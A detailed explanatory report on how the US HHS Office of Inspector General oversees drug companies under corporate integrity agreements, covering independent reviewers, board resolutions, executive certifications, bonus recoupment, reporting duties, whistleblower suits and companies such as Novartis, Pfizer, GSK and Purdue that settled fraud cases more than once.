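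The Veloxis agreement partly makes up for this weakness by requiring the company's own compliance staff or other trained employees to watch sales staff at work. These observers must be independent of the department they are monitoring. At the talks they attend, they check the slides, what the speaker says and how the sales representatives behave. On a ride-along, they sit in on all of a representative's meetings with doctors that day and write a report.

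The minimum number of ride-alongs a year is 20 or 15% of the number of field staff, whichever is larger. At the 15% rate, the average representative would spend less than one day with an observer over the five-year agreement. Representatives are also likely to behave better with a compliance officer in the car.

Records can show conduct that nobody observed. Each year Veloxis must review records on at least two of its products, covering every sales district that promotes them. The records include emails, texts, expense reports, notes of sales calls and any surveys that ask doctors what a representative told them. Veloxis must also audit at least 25 of its consulting arrangements a year, or 20% if that is more, along with smaller samples of its research, publication and specialty pharmacy arrangements.

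The results go to the company's compliance officer. OIG receives them in the annual report, with copies of any ride-along reports of improper promotion or other misconduct. OIG learns far more about the sales force this way than its own staff could, but the method depends on employees being willing to report their colleagues.

### OIG's own capacity

OIG has broad powers to check compliance itself. Under the Veloxis agreement, it can inspect and copy records, visit any of the company's locations without notice, and interview employees who consent. But staffing limits how much it can check. When GAO reviewed the program, a core team of eight (a manager, four attorneys, a program analyst and two paralegals) monitored most of the agreements, with help from other attorneys in the office.

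OIG made 211 site visits under the agreements it signed between July 2005 and July 2017, or about 18 a year. Two officials usually went, and they stayed a day or a day and a half. That is roughly 35 to 53 person-days on site per year for the whole program. OIG made repeat visits under 30 of the agreements. It visited one company ten times, at six locations, and eventually excluded it.

HHS-OIG's site visits last one and a half to two days on average, and occasionally up to three for a large company, according to its guidance updated in September 2025. OIG chooses which companies to visit partly by looking for signs of trouble, such as penalties, high error rates, allegations of noncompliance or a change of leadership. Officials read the log of staff concerns, tour the site and interview employees, often one on one. An employee may bring a company representative, but OIG often asks that the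 representative not be the compliance officer, since the questions may be about the compliance officer's work.

These visits can be useful, as they were at Kindred Healthcare. But two people cannot learn much about a national sales force in two days, so for a large drug company OIG has to rely on the IRO and the company's own monitoring.

The workload may have become more manageable since GAO's review because OIG now signs fewer agreements. But the staffing figures are from 2018 or earlier, and the newer agreements can be demanding to monitor. Veloxis, for example, must include 32 kinds of information in each annual report.

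### Whether a paid reviewer can be independent

An IRO may go easy on the company that pays it, because it wants to be kept for the next year's review and may hope for other work. It can be lenient without lying, for example by accepting a weak business case for paying a consultant or by describing a serious problem as an opportunity for improvement.

Some IROs have been willing to report bad news, as Friendship Home Healthcare's reviewer did when it rejected nearly all the claims it sampled. Such cases are only limited evidence of independence, because a lenient review is less likely to lead to a penalty and so to appear in the enforcement record. Medicare claims also have fairly definite rules, whereas a drug company's reviewer often has to judge whether the company needed a doctor's advice, which leaves more room for leniency.

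OIG's main safeguard is its independence guidance, which relies on the government auditing standards known as the Yellow Book. The basic principle is that auditors should not make management decisions for a client or audit their own work. Each IRO report must include a statement that the firm has assessed its independence, with a summary of all its current and past work for the company. Past work does not automatically disqualify a firm. The firm can go ahead unless OIG objects to the company's choice within 30 days.

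OIG can also force a company to replace its IRO. Under the Veloxis agreement, OIG must first explain why it thinks the reviewer is unqualified, lacks independence or has done its job badly. Veloxis then has 30 days to respond. If OIG is not satisfied, Veloxis must hire another firm within 60 days, and OIG has the final say. A company that dismisses its IRO must tell OIG why, which makes it harder to drop a tough reviewer quietly. GAO did not report how often OIG has ordered a replacement.

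Veloxis must also keep the draft reports and letters it exchanges with its IRO and give them to OIG on request. OIG could therefore check whether a harsh finding in a draft became milder in the final version. This protection depends on someone at OIG asking for the drafts and having time to read them.

Quality monitors avoid part of the problem because OIG selects them. The company still pays, but it cannot choose a sympathetic expert. But OIG reserves these monitors for cases involving patient care, so a drug company accused of paying kickbacks normally chooses its own reviewer.

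Letting the government choose the monitor risks favoritism instead. In 2007 the US attorney for New Jersey, Chris Christie, picked the consulting firm of his former boss, former attorney general John Ashcroft, to monitor the hip and knee maker Zimmer under a deferred prosecution agreement. Zimmer told investors it expected to pay the firm between $28 million and $52 million. After public criticism, the Justice Department issued rules in 2008 that required officials to avoid conflicts of interest and a committee to consider candidates.

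Little research directly examines whether corporate monitors change behavior, partly because their reports are usually confidential. In *The Corporate Monitor* (2007), Vikramaditya Khanna and Timothy Dickinson studied the terms of monitors' appointments and interviewed monitors. That approach is better suited to describing monitors' powers than to measuring their effect on misconduct.

The best evidence on reviewer independence comes from a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors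 at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show exactly how much each contributed. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also simpler than judging a consulting contract. Still, the experiment gives good reason to worry about any system in which companies choose and pay their own reviewers. OIG could most easily copy the repeat measurements, since it already has the authority to recheck a sample of claims itself, although according to its own guidance it typically does not do so on site visits.

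## Board resolutions, executive certifications and duties to report

Outside reviewers see only a sample of what a drug company does, so OIG depends on people inside the company for the rest. Directors and managers sign statements about compliance every year, and the company files regular reports and promptly notifies OIG of certain events.

### What each signature commits its signer to

The board's resolution covers the compliance program as a whole. HHS-OIG's 2026 agreement with Veloxis requires every director to sign one each year. The directors state that the board "has made a reasonable inquiry into the operations" of the program, including the work of the compliance officer and the committee of department leaders that oversees compliance. They conclude that, to the best of the board's knowledge, the company "has implemented an effective compliance program" to meet the rules of the federal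 health programs, the FDA and the agreement itself.

The directors state that they have looked into the compliance program and believe it works. They do not promise that nobody at the company broke the law, since a company with a good program can still employ someone who pays kickbacks. The agreement defines neither "reasonable" nor "effective", but OIG can at least check whether the board made an inquiry. It can ask for the information the directors relied on, and the annual report must give the dates of the compliance officer's reports to the board. The directors' conclusion is harder to disprove, because a director who sincerely but wrongly believed the program worked has not signed a false statement.

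Department heads promise more, each certifying that, to the best of their knowledge, the department "is in compliance" with the health programs' rules, the FDA's rules and the corporate integrity agreement. The certification covers what the department does, so a department with excellent policies could still fail to meet it. Knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency is a crime, and because the signers also acknowledge that the government will rely on the certification, they cannot easily argue later that it was internal paperwork.

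The Veloxis agreement requires the holders of 16 positions to certify, from the chief commercial officer and chief medical officer down to three regional business directors, and OIG can add others. HHS-OIG's 2012 agreement with the British drug maker GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) named more senior people, such as the company's US president and the heads of its commercial units and research. A regional director is more likely than a company president to know what happened at a particular dinner, although naming regional directors is also easier at a company as small as Veloxis.

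GSK's managers also had to certify that they had "taken steps to promote such compliance". The Veloxis wording leaves this out, which seems a loss because a manager's own actions are easier to check than the conduct of a whole department. The Veloxis agreement instead specifies what managers should base their certification on, including departmental data and conversations with employees.

The chief executive and the compliance officer sign a third kind of statement, which accompanies the company's reports to OIG. They certify that the company is complying with the CIA, apart from any exceptions the report describes, and that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe the report is accurate. In each annual report they also certify, to the best of their knowledge, that the company gave its independent review organization complete and accurate documents. This is one of the more useful promises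 in the agreement because the reviewer relies heavily on those documents.

### When a director or manager cannot sign

A board that cannot adopt the resolution must explain why in writing and describe what it is doing to make the program effective. The Veloxis agreement has no separate procedure for a single dissenting director, but every director must sign, so one refusal would apparently leave the board without a valid resolution and require it to provide the written explanation.

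A department head with a problem to report can still sign the certification and list the exceptions below it. If the problem is too serious for that, the department head must explain in writing why they cannot certify. Veloxis' managers need only give reasons, but GSK's also had to describe how they were fixing the problem.

The agreement sets no separate penalty for honestly explaining why a certification can't be made, though the underlying problem may be a breach. A false certification can cost the company, but not the signer, a fixed penalty. It is also a material breach, so OIG could exclude the company. A director or manager with doubts therefore has good reason to write them down, but an explanation is likely to attract OIG's attention, so colleagues may press for a signature without one.

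### The board's duties from Tenet to Kinex

OIG first placed duties of this kind on the board of Tenet Healthcare, a hospital chain that signed its CIA in 2006. According to *Board Level Mandates in Corporate Integrity Agreements*, Tenet's board had to review how well the compliance staff did their jobs and send OIG a resolution describing its review. Most of the CIAs that GAO sampled from 2010 to 2017 also gave the board specific duties. GSK's 2012 agreement required quarterly board meetings on compliance and a resolution with almost the same wording as Veloxis' 2026 resolution.

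GSK's plea agreement also required the company's US president and its board to review the compliance program each year and report directly to the Justice Department, according to Debevoise's *GSK $3 Billion Settlement Reflects Continued Expansion in Scope* (2012). The law firm called the department's direct involvement in compliance "troubling". The advantage for the government was that a false report would go straight to the office that could prosecute over it.

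The current version of the board's duties comes from the agreement that Kinex Medical, a Wisconsin seller of knee, shoulder and hip braces, signed in March 2026. As Arnold & Porter describe it, the Kinex agreement requires:

- at least one independent director, who is not an owner, employee or executive
- a board meeting at least once a quarter with the compliance officer, without managers, lawyers or other employees in the room
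- an independent compliance expert to evaluate the program for the board
- a written response from the board, with a plan to correct any problems

HHS-OIG's new template for corporate integrity agreements makes independent directors and a compliance expert standard requirements. The agency's 2017 agreement with the heart-monitoring company Medi-Lynx already required independent directors, and some earlier agreements required a compliance expert. Hall Render's *OIG's New CIA Template Enhances Compliance Obligations for Health Care Organizations* (2026) therefore overstates the change when it describes the template as formalizing expectations that had previously been only suggestions. Arnold & Porter expects the independent director to matter most at privately held companies and those owned by private equity firms, where insiders could previously fill every board seat.

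The resolution needs every director's signature, so a single independent director can refuse to sign and force the board to explain itself to OIG. This gives that director more influence over the resolution than over most board decisions, where the other directors can easily outvote them.

The private session may not be mandatory, although both law firms describe it that way. The agreements that OIG signed with Modern Nuclear in April and Veloxis in August, which follow the same template, require the board to meet at least quarterly to oversee the program and the compliance officer's performance. They mention the private session in parentheses after "e.g.", as an example of how to do so. A board that always met the compliance officer with the chief executive present could argue that it had complied.

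HHS-OIG enforces the duty to keep the board informed. It fined a company called PSA $22,500 because the company's compliance officer had not reported directly to the board in the first quarter of 2017 and its compliance committee had not met every quarter that year. Missed meetings are easy to prove from a calendar, but OIG would not have imposed this penalty for a meeting at which the directors asked no useful questions.

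### The board compliance expert

The board compliance expert is supposed to give directors an assessment that does not come from management. At Veloxis, the expert writes a report with recommendations after each of the two reviews. The board must respond in writing and say how it will correct any problems. OIG receives the report and the response, and can ask for the minutes of the expert's meetings with the board.

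The expert's job overlaps with that of the independent review organization, but the organization checks specific systems and payments, while the expert judges whether the whole program works. To ensure independence, Veloxis cannot choose an expert whose current or past relationship with the company would make a reasonable person doubt their objectivity, and the expert must disclose any such relationships in a signed statement.

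Earlier agreements gave the expert a larger role in some ways. *Board Level Mandates* cites the agreement with Tuomey, a South Carolina hospital system, as a good example. Under such agreements, the expert had to attend every board meeting at which the compliance officer gave a presentation, and OIG could decide whether the expert was acceptable. The Veloxis clause on the expert includes neither requirement. An expert at those meetings can notice when directors ignore a warning, while one who reviews the program twice in five years has to reconstruct this from minutes. The directors must also sign their resolution in the second, third and fifth years, when nobody performs the review.

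### Keeping compliance apart from legal and finance

The compliance officer supplies much of the information behind all these signatures. OIG has long tried to keep the officer independent of the company's lawyers and accountants. Its 2007 agreement with Kohal Pharmacy stated that the compliance officer could not be the general counsel or chief financial officer, or work under either.

A general counsel's job is to protect the company from legal liability, which can mean disclosing as little as possible. A compliance officer under a CIA, however, may have to disclose a probable violation of law within weeks, so someone with both jobs would have conflicting duties about what to report. The conflict between compliance and finance is simpler, since the practices that a compliance officer ought to stop may be bringing in revenue.

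The 2026 template further separates the compliance officer from other functions. Veloxis' compliance officer may not lead the legal or finance department, report to either, or give the company legal or financial advice. The officer also may not have any responsibility for promoting drugs or for the company's arrangements with specialty pharmacies. OIG can object to other duties if it thinks they interfere with the job. Hall Render counts ten detailed responsibilities for the compliance officer in the new template, up from four in earlier agreements.

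Veloxis' compliance officer must report to the chief executive or the board and deal with other senior leaders as an equal. GSK's compliance officer reported to a senior vice president, who reported to the chief executive, and this extra layer of management could keep bad news from reaching the top. Both agreements also let the officer go to the board at any time. Direct access matters most when the chief executive is part of the problem. Veloxis' former chief executive had approved falsified expense reports, and a compliance officer who could report only to him would have had no one else to tell.

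The company still employs the compliance officer and can dismiss them. It must tell OIG within five days if the officer or their duties change, which at least gives OIG a chance to ask why. Failing to meet the requirements for the position is itself a material breach.

### Recovering bonuses at GlaxoSmithKline

A certification exposes executives to prosecution, but prosecutions are uncertain and slow. GSK's 2012 agreement added a more direct financial threat, the Executive Financial Recoupment Program. Current and former executives involved in "significant misconduct" could lose up to three years of performance pay (annual bonuses and long-term incentives). The law firm Hunton explained that an executive's pay was also at risk if subordinates engaged in significant misconduct.

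The trade magazine MM&M reported that this was the first use of such a program, and that the government had not said why it added the program. A commentator quoted by Compliance Week called putting pressure on individuals a "really promising approach for deterrence". OIG has used the idea again, including in agreements with the drug maker Mallinckrodt and the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen. The Pink Sheet's *GSK's DoJ Settlement Requires Execs To Forfeit Bonuses If Misconduct Occurs* (2012) notes the AmerisourceBergen example in a related item.

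Under the Veloxis agreement, a program of this kind has two triggers. The first is significant misconduct by the executive, defined as breaking the law or seriously breaking a company policy on matters such as drug promotion. The second is significant misconduct by employees in the executive's unit, if it was more than an isolated incident and the executive knew or should have known about it. In either case, the misconduct must be serious enough that the executive would have been ineligible for the award if the company had known about it before paying.

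Veloxis must open a review within 30 days of discovering a possible trigger, or of hearing about one in writing from a federal agency. A committee of senior staff from compliance, legal, human resources and internal audit investigates and records its decision and reasons. Executives cannot sit on the committee while it considers their own case, and the board must approve a decision about an executive officer such as the chief executive. If the committee decides to recover the money, the company must try to collect it and, if necessary, sue. The company can drop the claim for good cause, for example if the executive cannot afford to pay.

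The executives most likely to know about misconduct may be the committee members' colleagues or bosses. OIG can start the process with a written notice and receives an annual report on the outcome, but it does not decide the case. The committee could find that an executive had no reason to know what the sales force was doing, and the agreement gives OIG no express power to overrule that finding.

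The program also covers only awards that Veloxis makes from the start of its 2027 bonus year, so it excludes bonuses from the years when the company was paying kickbacks. That limits its value as punishment, although it can still deter future misconduct.

There appears to be no public record of GSK recovering money from an executive under the 2012 program. This is weak evidence about whether the program worked. Executives may have behaved well because their bonuses were at risk, the company may have avoided finding misconduct, or it may have recovered money privately.

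According to Hunton, GSK's agreement also required the company to stop basing sales representatives' pay on sales goals for their territories. This could plausibly have influenced day-to-day selling more than the recovery program did, because it changed every representative's incentives immediately. A recovery program takes effect only after someone discovers misconduct and a committee acts on it.

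### What the company must report, and when

The table lists the main reports that Veloxis owes under its agreement, along with the letter it must post for doctors.

| Document | Deadline | Main contents | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation report | 120 days after the CIA takes effect | Who holds each compliance role; policies, training and systems | Not routinely |
| Annual report | 60 days after each year ends | Resolution, certifications, outside reviews and the company's responses | Not routinely |
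| Reportable event | 30 days after the company determines that one exists | What happened, why, who was involved and what the company did | OIG posts some information |
| Notice of a government investigation | 30 days after the company receives notice | The allegation, the agency and the status of the case | Not routinely |
| Letters exchanged with the FDA about improper promotion | 30 days after the date of the letter | A copy of the letter | Not routinely by OIG; the FDA publishes its own warning letters |
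| Letter to doctors | 30 days after the CIA takes effect | The settlement and how to report bad practices | Yes, for at least 180 days |

The implementation report shows whether the company has set up what it promised. The annual report shows how the program is working, and contains the signed statements along with evidence OIG can use to check them. For example, OIG can compare a sales director's certification with ride-along reports of improper promotion in that director's region. If the company used generative AI to prepare the report, it must explain how and confirm that it checked the results.

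Annual reports are too slow for the most serious matters, so the company has to report those separately. GAO found that OIG's internal guidance gave monitors 60 days to review an annual report. If something went wrong in the first weeks of a year, OIG might not finish reading about it until almost 16 months later.

A reportable event includes anything that a reasonable person would consider a probable violation of the laws governing the health programs, if the violation could lead to criminal or civil penalties or exclusion. For a drug maker, it also includes a probable violation of the FDA's marketing rules. The company must also report if it hires someone whom OIG has excluded or files for bankruptcy. A report on a probable violation must name the people the company believes were involved and explain the root cause.

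The 30-day reporting period starts when the company determines that a reportable event exists, which may be long after an employee first raises the concern. GSK's agreement expressly allowed the company a reasonable opportunity to investigate first. Some delay is sensible, because OIG would learn little from unverified concerns. But a company could put off reporting by continuing to investigate. OIG can spot such a delay using the disclosure log, which records when the company received each concern.

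The duty to report government investigations has a different weakness. It begins only when the company learns of the case, and False Claims Act suits start under seal, so a whistleblower may have sued months or years before the company finds out. Once the company knows, it must tell OIG which agency is investigating, even if nobody has proved anything, and report again within 30 days of the outcome.

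One reporting duty is specific to drug makers. The company must send OIG any written communication with the FDA that materially discusses actual or potential improper promotion, whichever side wrote it, so OIG does not have to rely on the FDA to pass it on. The FDA regulates drug promotion and may therefore learn about off-label marketing before OIG does. GAO found this duty in both of the manufacturer agreements it sampled.

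Outsiders can read the CIA and the letter to doctors, but they cannot routinely read the board's resolution or find out whether a manager refused to certify. An investor or patient who wanted to know whether the board had doubts would have to file a public records request. The company must log every call and message it receives in response to the letter and give OIG a summary and, on request, the full log.

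### Disclosure programs and whistleblower suits

A disclosure program lets employees raise concerns inside the company. At Veloxis, they can go directly to the compliance officer or use an anonymous channel, and the company cannot require them to speak to their manager first. The compliance officer must log each concern, look into it and ensure appropriate follow-up. The log includes the findings, any corrective action and whether the company referred the matter to the authorities, even for concerns that turn out to be unrelated to fraud.

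OIG's new template covers more kinds of complaint than a traditional hotline. Arnold & Porter notes that companies should track emails and concerns escalated by managers as well as formal complaints. Otherwise a company could keep its log short by not counting an email to a supervisor as a disclosure.

A whistleblower who sues under the False Claims Act takes the concern to the government and a court instead of the company's disclosure program. The company does not control the investigation, and the whistleblower usually receives between 15% and 30% of any recovery. An employee who uses the disclosure program gets no such reward. But the program accepts reports of problems that could never support a lawsuit, such as a confusing policy or a bad plan that nobody has carried out yet. It can therefore catch a problem before the government loses any money.

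An employee can use both routes, for example by reporting a sham consulting contract internally and then suing if nothing changes. The False Claims Act requires proof that the company acted knowingly, and a log entry showing that it received a detailed warning would be strong evidence for the government. This gives the company a reason to take the entry seriously, but it also gives a dishonest compliance officer a reason to keep the entry vague.

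The whistleblower has little further role once the case settles. The whistleblower was a party to the U.S. Department of Justice's settlement with Veloxis, but only OIG and the company are parties to the CIA. The CIA gives the whistleblower no right to see the annual reports or demand a penalty.

Whistleblower suits led to 31 of the 37 drug-company agreements in GAO's data, compared with about half of the other agreements (305 of 615). Whistleblower cases accounted for $16.1 billion of the $19.2 billion in settlements, and four drug cases made up a third of that $16.1 billion.

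Whistleblowers probably matter more in drug cases than in hospital cases because the fraud is harder to see from outside. A hospital that bills for too many expensive procedures may stand out in Medicare's data. But a prescription that results from a drug company's kickback looks ordinary, and the evidence of the kickback is in emails, expense reports and employees' memories.

The 31 cases suggest that OIG would have missed most of these drug companies if it had relied on audits and self-reporting. They do not show that disclosure programs fail, because the suits came before the agreements they led to. Whistleblowers also started the newer Veloxis and Kinex cases. According to HHS-OIG's page on Kinex, the company paid $6.9 million after the government followed up the whistleblower's information.

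Internal reporting channels work less well when senior management is involved. At Veloxis, for example, the compliance officer must regularly share information about disclosures with the chief executive as well as the board. Anonymous reporting offers some protection, but in a small department a detailed report may reveal who wrote it. The agreement forbids retaliation, but an employee who still expects it may prefer to consult a lawyer instead of using the hotline.

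### Whether a signature changes behavior

The best argument for certifications is that they push managers to find out whether their staff are complying. A sales director who must sign one has a reason to ask awkward questions beforehand. The signature also identifies who was responsible for finding out. Without it, each manager in a large company can assume that compliance was somebody else's job.

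This argument applies mainly to people who are honest but inattentive. The people at Veloxis who falsified expense reports might have been willing to sign a false certification too. Requiring a signature would deter such people only if they expected someone to check what they had certified.

OIG stopped using Certification of Compliance Agreements, which relied on annual certifications that it could not readily verify. GAO adds that the agreements took significant resources to create. OIG's decision shows that it found a signature alone inadequate for oversight. But OIG did not conclude that companies with these agreements behaved worse, so its decision is little evidence of whether signing affects conduct.

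OIG has also rarely accused companies of signing falsely. Across the 652 agreements in GAO's data, only five noncompliance letters cited a false certification. These agreements can require many signatures. For example, over five years Veloxis should produce 80 departmental certifications, 12 signed statements from its chief executive and compliance officer on the accuracy of its reports, and five board resolutions. Many earlier agreements required fewer signatures, but five letters is still very few across 652 agreements.

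It could mean that nearly everyone told the truth, or that OIG rarely had evidence to the contrary. Managers certify only to what they know, so to prove a certification false, OIG would have to show that the department broke the rules and that the manager knew it. A manager who avoids learning about problems is therefore safer from that accusation than one who investigates and then leaves something out.

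The directors' statement that they made a reasonable inquiry deals with part of this problem, because a director who deliberately avoided asking questions could not truthfully sign it. Department heads are told to draw on data and conversations they already have, but they do not certify that they looked for violations. Adding that statement would make their certification easier to test.

Comparing companies with and without certifications would be better evidence of whether certifications work than counting accusations. GAO's sample of CIAs included companies of both kinds. But OIG did not choose at random which companies had to certify. If it chose the companies that worried it most, those companies might have had more violations afterward even if the certifications helped.

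## Drug companies that settled more than once

Several large drug companies signed a CIA and later settled another fraud case. A later settlement does not necessarily mean the agreement failed, because cases can take so long that the settlement may concern conduct from before the company signed.

### The timing test

In a true repeat case, a company breaks the law while its CIA is in force or after it expires. If the conduct ended before the company signed, the case does not count against the agreement, no matter when it settles. Misconduct during the agreement is the most direct evidence that it failed. A violation after expiry suggests that any benefit did not last, but it reflects less badly on the agreement because OIG was no longer supervising the company.

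Many schemes last for years and overlap with the start or end of an agreement. The table applies the test to five companies.

| Case | Dates of conduct | Earlier CIA | Timing of conduct | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, 2009: Lyrica promotion | After approval in December 2004 | Signed 2004 | During | Allegation, denied |
| Pfizer, 2018: payments through a charity | 2012–2016 | 2009–2014 | During and after | Allegation |
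| Novartis, 2015: pharmacy kickbacks for Exjade | 2008–2012 | From September 2010 | Before and during | Allegation, with some facts admitted |
| Novartis, 2020: speaker events | 2002–2011 | From September 2010 | Mostly before | Allegation, with some facts admitted |
| Novartis, 2020: payments through charities | 2010–2014 | From September 2010 | Mostly during | Allegation |
| GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), 2012: Avandia safety data | 2001–2007 | 2003–2010 | Before and during | Guilty plea |
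| Ivax (Teva), 2014: payments to a doctor | Not established | In its final year | Unclear | Allegation |
| Purdue, sentenced 2026: opioid marketing and kickbacks | 2007–2017 | 2007–2012 | During and after | Guilty plea |

### Purdue and Novartis

Purdue is the clearest failure. It signed a five-year CIA in 2007 to resolve a case over its marketing of OxyContin. HHS-OIG's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* (2026) dates a further set of crimes from 2007 to 2017, spanning the agreement and about five years after it. Purdue marketed opioids to hundreds of prescribers despite having good reason to believe they were prescribing them without a legitimate medical purpose. It also paid kickbacks through a speaker program and misled the Drug Enforcement Administration about its efforts to keep the drugs off the illegal market. On April 28, 2026, a federal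 court in New Jersey ordered it to pay more than $5 billion in criminal penalties.

Novartis signed its first agreement in September 2010 as part of a $422.5 million resolution over off-label promotion and kickbacks, announced in the Department of Justice's *Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corp. to Pay More Than $420 Million*. The agreement already required an annual board review with an outside expert, certifications by senior executives, and publication of the company's payments to doctors on its website.

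The government sued Novartis twice in April 2013. One suit concerned specialty pharmacies, which dispense expensive drugs for serious conditions. Novartis controlled which pharmacies received new patients for Exjade, a drug that removes excess iron from the body. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces $370 Million Civil Fraud Settlement Against Novartis Pharmaceuticals*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the company sent more patients from 2008 to 2012 to the pharmacies that got the most people to refill their prescriptions. Pharmacy staff called patients to encourage refills and understated the drug's risks, which included kidney and liver failure. In July 2011, less than a year into its corporate integrity agreement, Novartis also offered rebates to a Mississippi pharmacy whose owner had agreed to recommend another of its drugs to doctors. Novartis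 settled for $390 million in November 2015 and admitted many facts about its dealings with the pharmacies.

The other suit, over paid speaker events, is weaker evidence against the agreement because the settlement covered 2002 to 2011, and the agreement was in force for only about the last 14 months of the alleged scheme. The Department of Justice's *United States Files Complaint Against Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corp. for Allegedly Paying Kickbacks* describes a Valentine's Day meal for two that cost $3,127, and "speaker programs" on fishing trips and at Hooters restaurants.

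Those 14 months still matter because the government alleged that sham events continued after September 2010 and that nobody at Novartis was responsible for checking the speaker data for signs of abuse. Novartis promoted some sales representatives who had broken its rules on speaker events. When it settled for $678 million in 2020, the company admitted that more than 12,000 events had considerably exceeded its own limit of $125 per person for meals. That admission covers the whole decade, so it does not show how many of these events took place under the agreement.

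*Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces $678 Million Settlement Of Fraud Lawsuit*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, also quotes advice that Novartis's chief compliance officer gave in training: "If you don't have to write it, don't. Consider using the phone." Any agreement that depends on reviewing documents has a serious problem when the person in charge of compliance teaches employees to leave fewer of them.

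Novartis also paid $51.25 million at the same time to settle a separate case over its support for charities that help patients with their share of drug costs (Novartis, 2020). That conduct ran from 2010 to 2014, according to Novartis, so most of it took place under the agreement. The case is much smaller than the one over speaker events, but it counts more heavily against the CIA by the timing test.

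### Pfizer, GSK and Ivax

Pfizer's 2018 agreement was its fourth by OIG's count (HHS-OIG, *Corporate Integrity Agreement with Pfizer Inc. (#4)*). The first, in 2002, followed a case over Medicaid rebates for the cholesterol drug Lipitor. The 2004 and 2009 agreements followed cases over off-label marketing, first of the epilepsy drug Neurontin and then of Bextra and other drugs.

One of those other drugs in the 2009 case was Lyrica, which the FDA first approved, for nerve pain, at the end of December 2004. Any off-label promotion of Lyrica must therefore have taken place after Pfizer signed its 2004 agreement. Pfizer said the 2009 settlement concerned "past promotional practices". It admitted some improper promotion of the antibiotic Zyvox but denied the other civil allegations.

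The conduct alleged in the 2018 case also overlapped with an agreement. The Department of Justice's *Drug Maker Pfizer Agrees to Pay $23.85 Million* describes claims that Pfizer used a foundation to cover Medicare patients' copayments for three of its drugs. Copayments give patients a reason to consider a drug's price, so a manufacturer that secretly covers them can charge Medicare more without losing customers. Euronews (2018) dates the alleged conduct from 2012 to 2016. Pfizer's third agreement ran into 2014, so it covered roughly half of that period.

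GSK's record is harder to interpret. Sidney Wolfe, a doctor who founded the health research group at the consumer organization Public Citizen, recounts the company's settlements in *Escalating Criminal and Civil Violations* (2014), a column for the *British Medical Journal*. GSK signed a CIA in 2003 after a case over Medicaid rebates. It settled another pricing case in 2005, which extended the agreement to 2010. In 2010 it paid $750 million over adulterated drugs from a factory in Puerto Rico, without a new CIA, and in 2012 it paid $3 billion.

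Wolfe argues that this sequence shows the agreements failed to curb GSK's behavior, but he gives the dates of the settlements, not of the conduct. Part of the 2012 case concerned GSK's promotion of the antidepressant Paxil for children from 1998 to 2003, most of it before or around the time of the first agreement. GSK also pleaded guilty to withholding safety data on the diabetes drug Avandia from the FDA between 2001 and 2007, which did overlap with the agreement. However, the 2003 agreement was mainly meant to make GSK report its prices accurately. It might have improved GSK's general respect for the law, but it was not designed to catch missing safety data.

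A settlement date can be misleading because a company under a CIA may be settling over conduct that predates the agreement. Teva, which owns Ivax, paid $27.6 million in March 2014 over alleged payments to one doctor who prescribed the antipsychotic clozapine. Citeline's *Teva False Claims Settlement Stems From Kickbacks To Single Doctor* notes that Ivax was then in the final year of a five-year CIA. If the payments ended before Ivax signed the agreement, the case is not evidence of whether it worked.

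### What the later agreements added

OIG usually responded to a new case by adding terms aimed at the latest scheme. In 2015 it extended Novartis's agreement by five years and required independent review of the company's dealings with specialty pharmacies. GSK's 2012 agreement introduced the recovery of executives' bonuses. Pfizer's 2018 agreement added controls meant to keep the company independent of the charities it funds.

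The most drastic change was in Novartis's 2020 agreement, which replaced the extended one. A law firm's summary on JD Supra lists the new limits on speaker events:

- no restaurants and no alcohol
- outside speakers may appear only by video
- events with outside speakers only in the 18 months after the FDA approves a new product or use
- at most $10,000 for each outside speaker and $100,000 for all of them together

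The 2010 agreement mainly required Novartis to have a compliance program and to certify that it worked. The 2020 terms removed most of the opportunity for kickbacks through speaker events. They are also much easier to enforce, because a paid outside speaker at a restaurant is a breach whatever the company's motive. The settlement includes the same limits, so the government can also take a violation to the federal court that approved the settlement. Novartis may have found the terms easier to accept because the pandemic had already moved many speaker events online.

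Terms added in this way may not cover the next scheme if it looks different. Novartis's 2010 settlement concerned payments to doctors, but some of the company's later alleged kickbacks went to pharmacies and charities. The general ban on kickbacks covered all of these, but the detailed reviews did not cover pharmacies until 2015. A company that knows what its reviewer examines may also find it easier to move misconduct elsewhere.

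### Why the counts of repeat cases differ

Public Citizen's *Big Pharma Settlements Highlight the Need for Tougher Enforcement* (2016), one of the two main counts of repeat cases, reported that 31 drug companies had reached more than one settlement with the federal government. The other, by GAO, counted agreements with OIG instead of settlements and found 15 entities with more than one.

| | Public Citizen | GAO |
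|---|---|---|
| Period | 1991–2015 | July 2005–July 2017 |
| Who could be counted | Drug manufacturers | All types of health care entities |
| What counted as a repeat | A second federal settlement, with or without a CIA | A second agreement with OIG |
| Extension of a CIA after a new settlement | The new settlement counted | Not a second agreement |
| Total | 31 companies | 15 entities |

In *Twenty-Five Years of Pharmaceutical Industry Criminal and Civil Penalties* (Almashat, Wolfe and Carome, 2016), Public Citizen included settlements that would not normally lead to a CIA, such as environmental cases, antitrust cases and a $3.4 billion tax settlement by GSK, listed under "financial violations". It attributed each settlement to the company that owned the business when it settled, so a buyer could be assigned a settlement over conduct that predated its purchase. It left out settlements with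 states alone, so it considered its figure an underestimate. The corrected table has 32 companies because the original counted the American company Merck and the unrelated German company Merck KGaA as one.

GAO's figure is low partly because of the period it covers and how it counts agreements. Pfizer signed four agreements, but only the 2009 one falls within that period. Novartis signed one new agreement in the period, in 2010, and its 2015 extension did not count as another. GAO reported separately that OIG had extended five agreements because of new settlements. Judging by the agreements described above, Pfizer, Novartis, GSK and Purdue would all be missing from GAO's 15.

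OIG officials told GAO that repeat agreements were rare and generally involved large corporations, with each agreement covering a different part of the business. That may describe the 15 fairly, but it does not fit Novartis well. Its 2010 and 2020 settlements both concerned payments that the same US company made to doctors through speaker programs.

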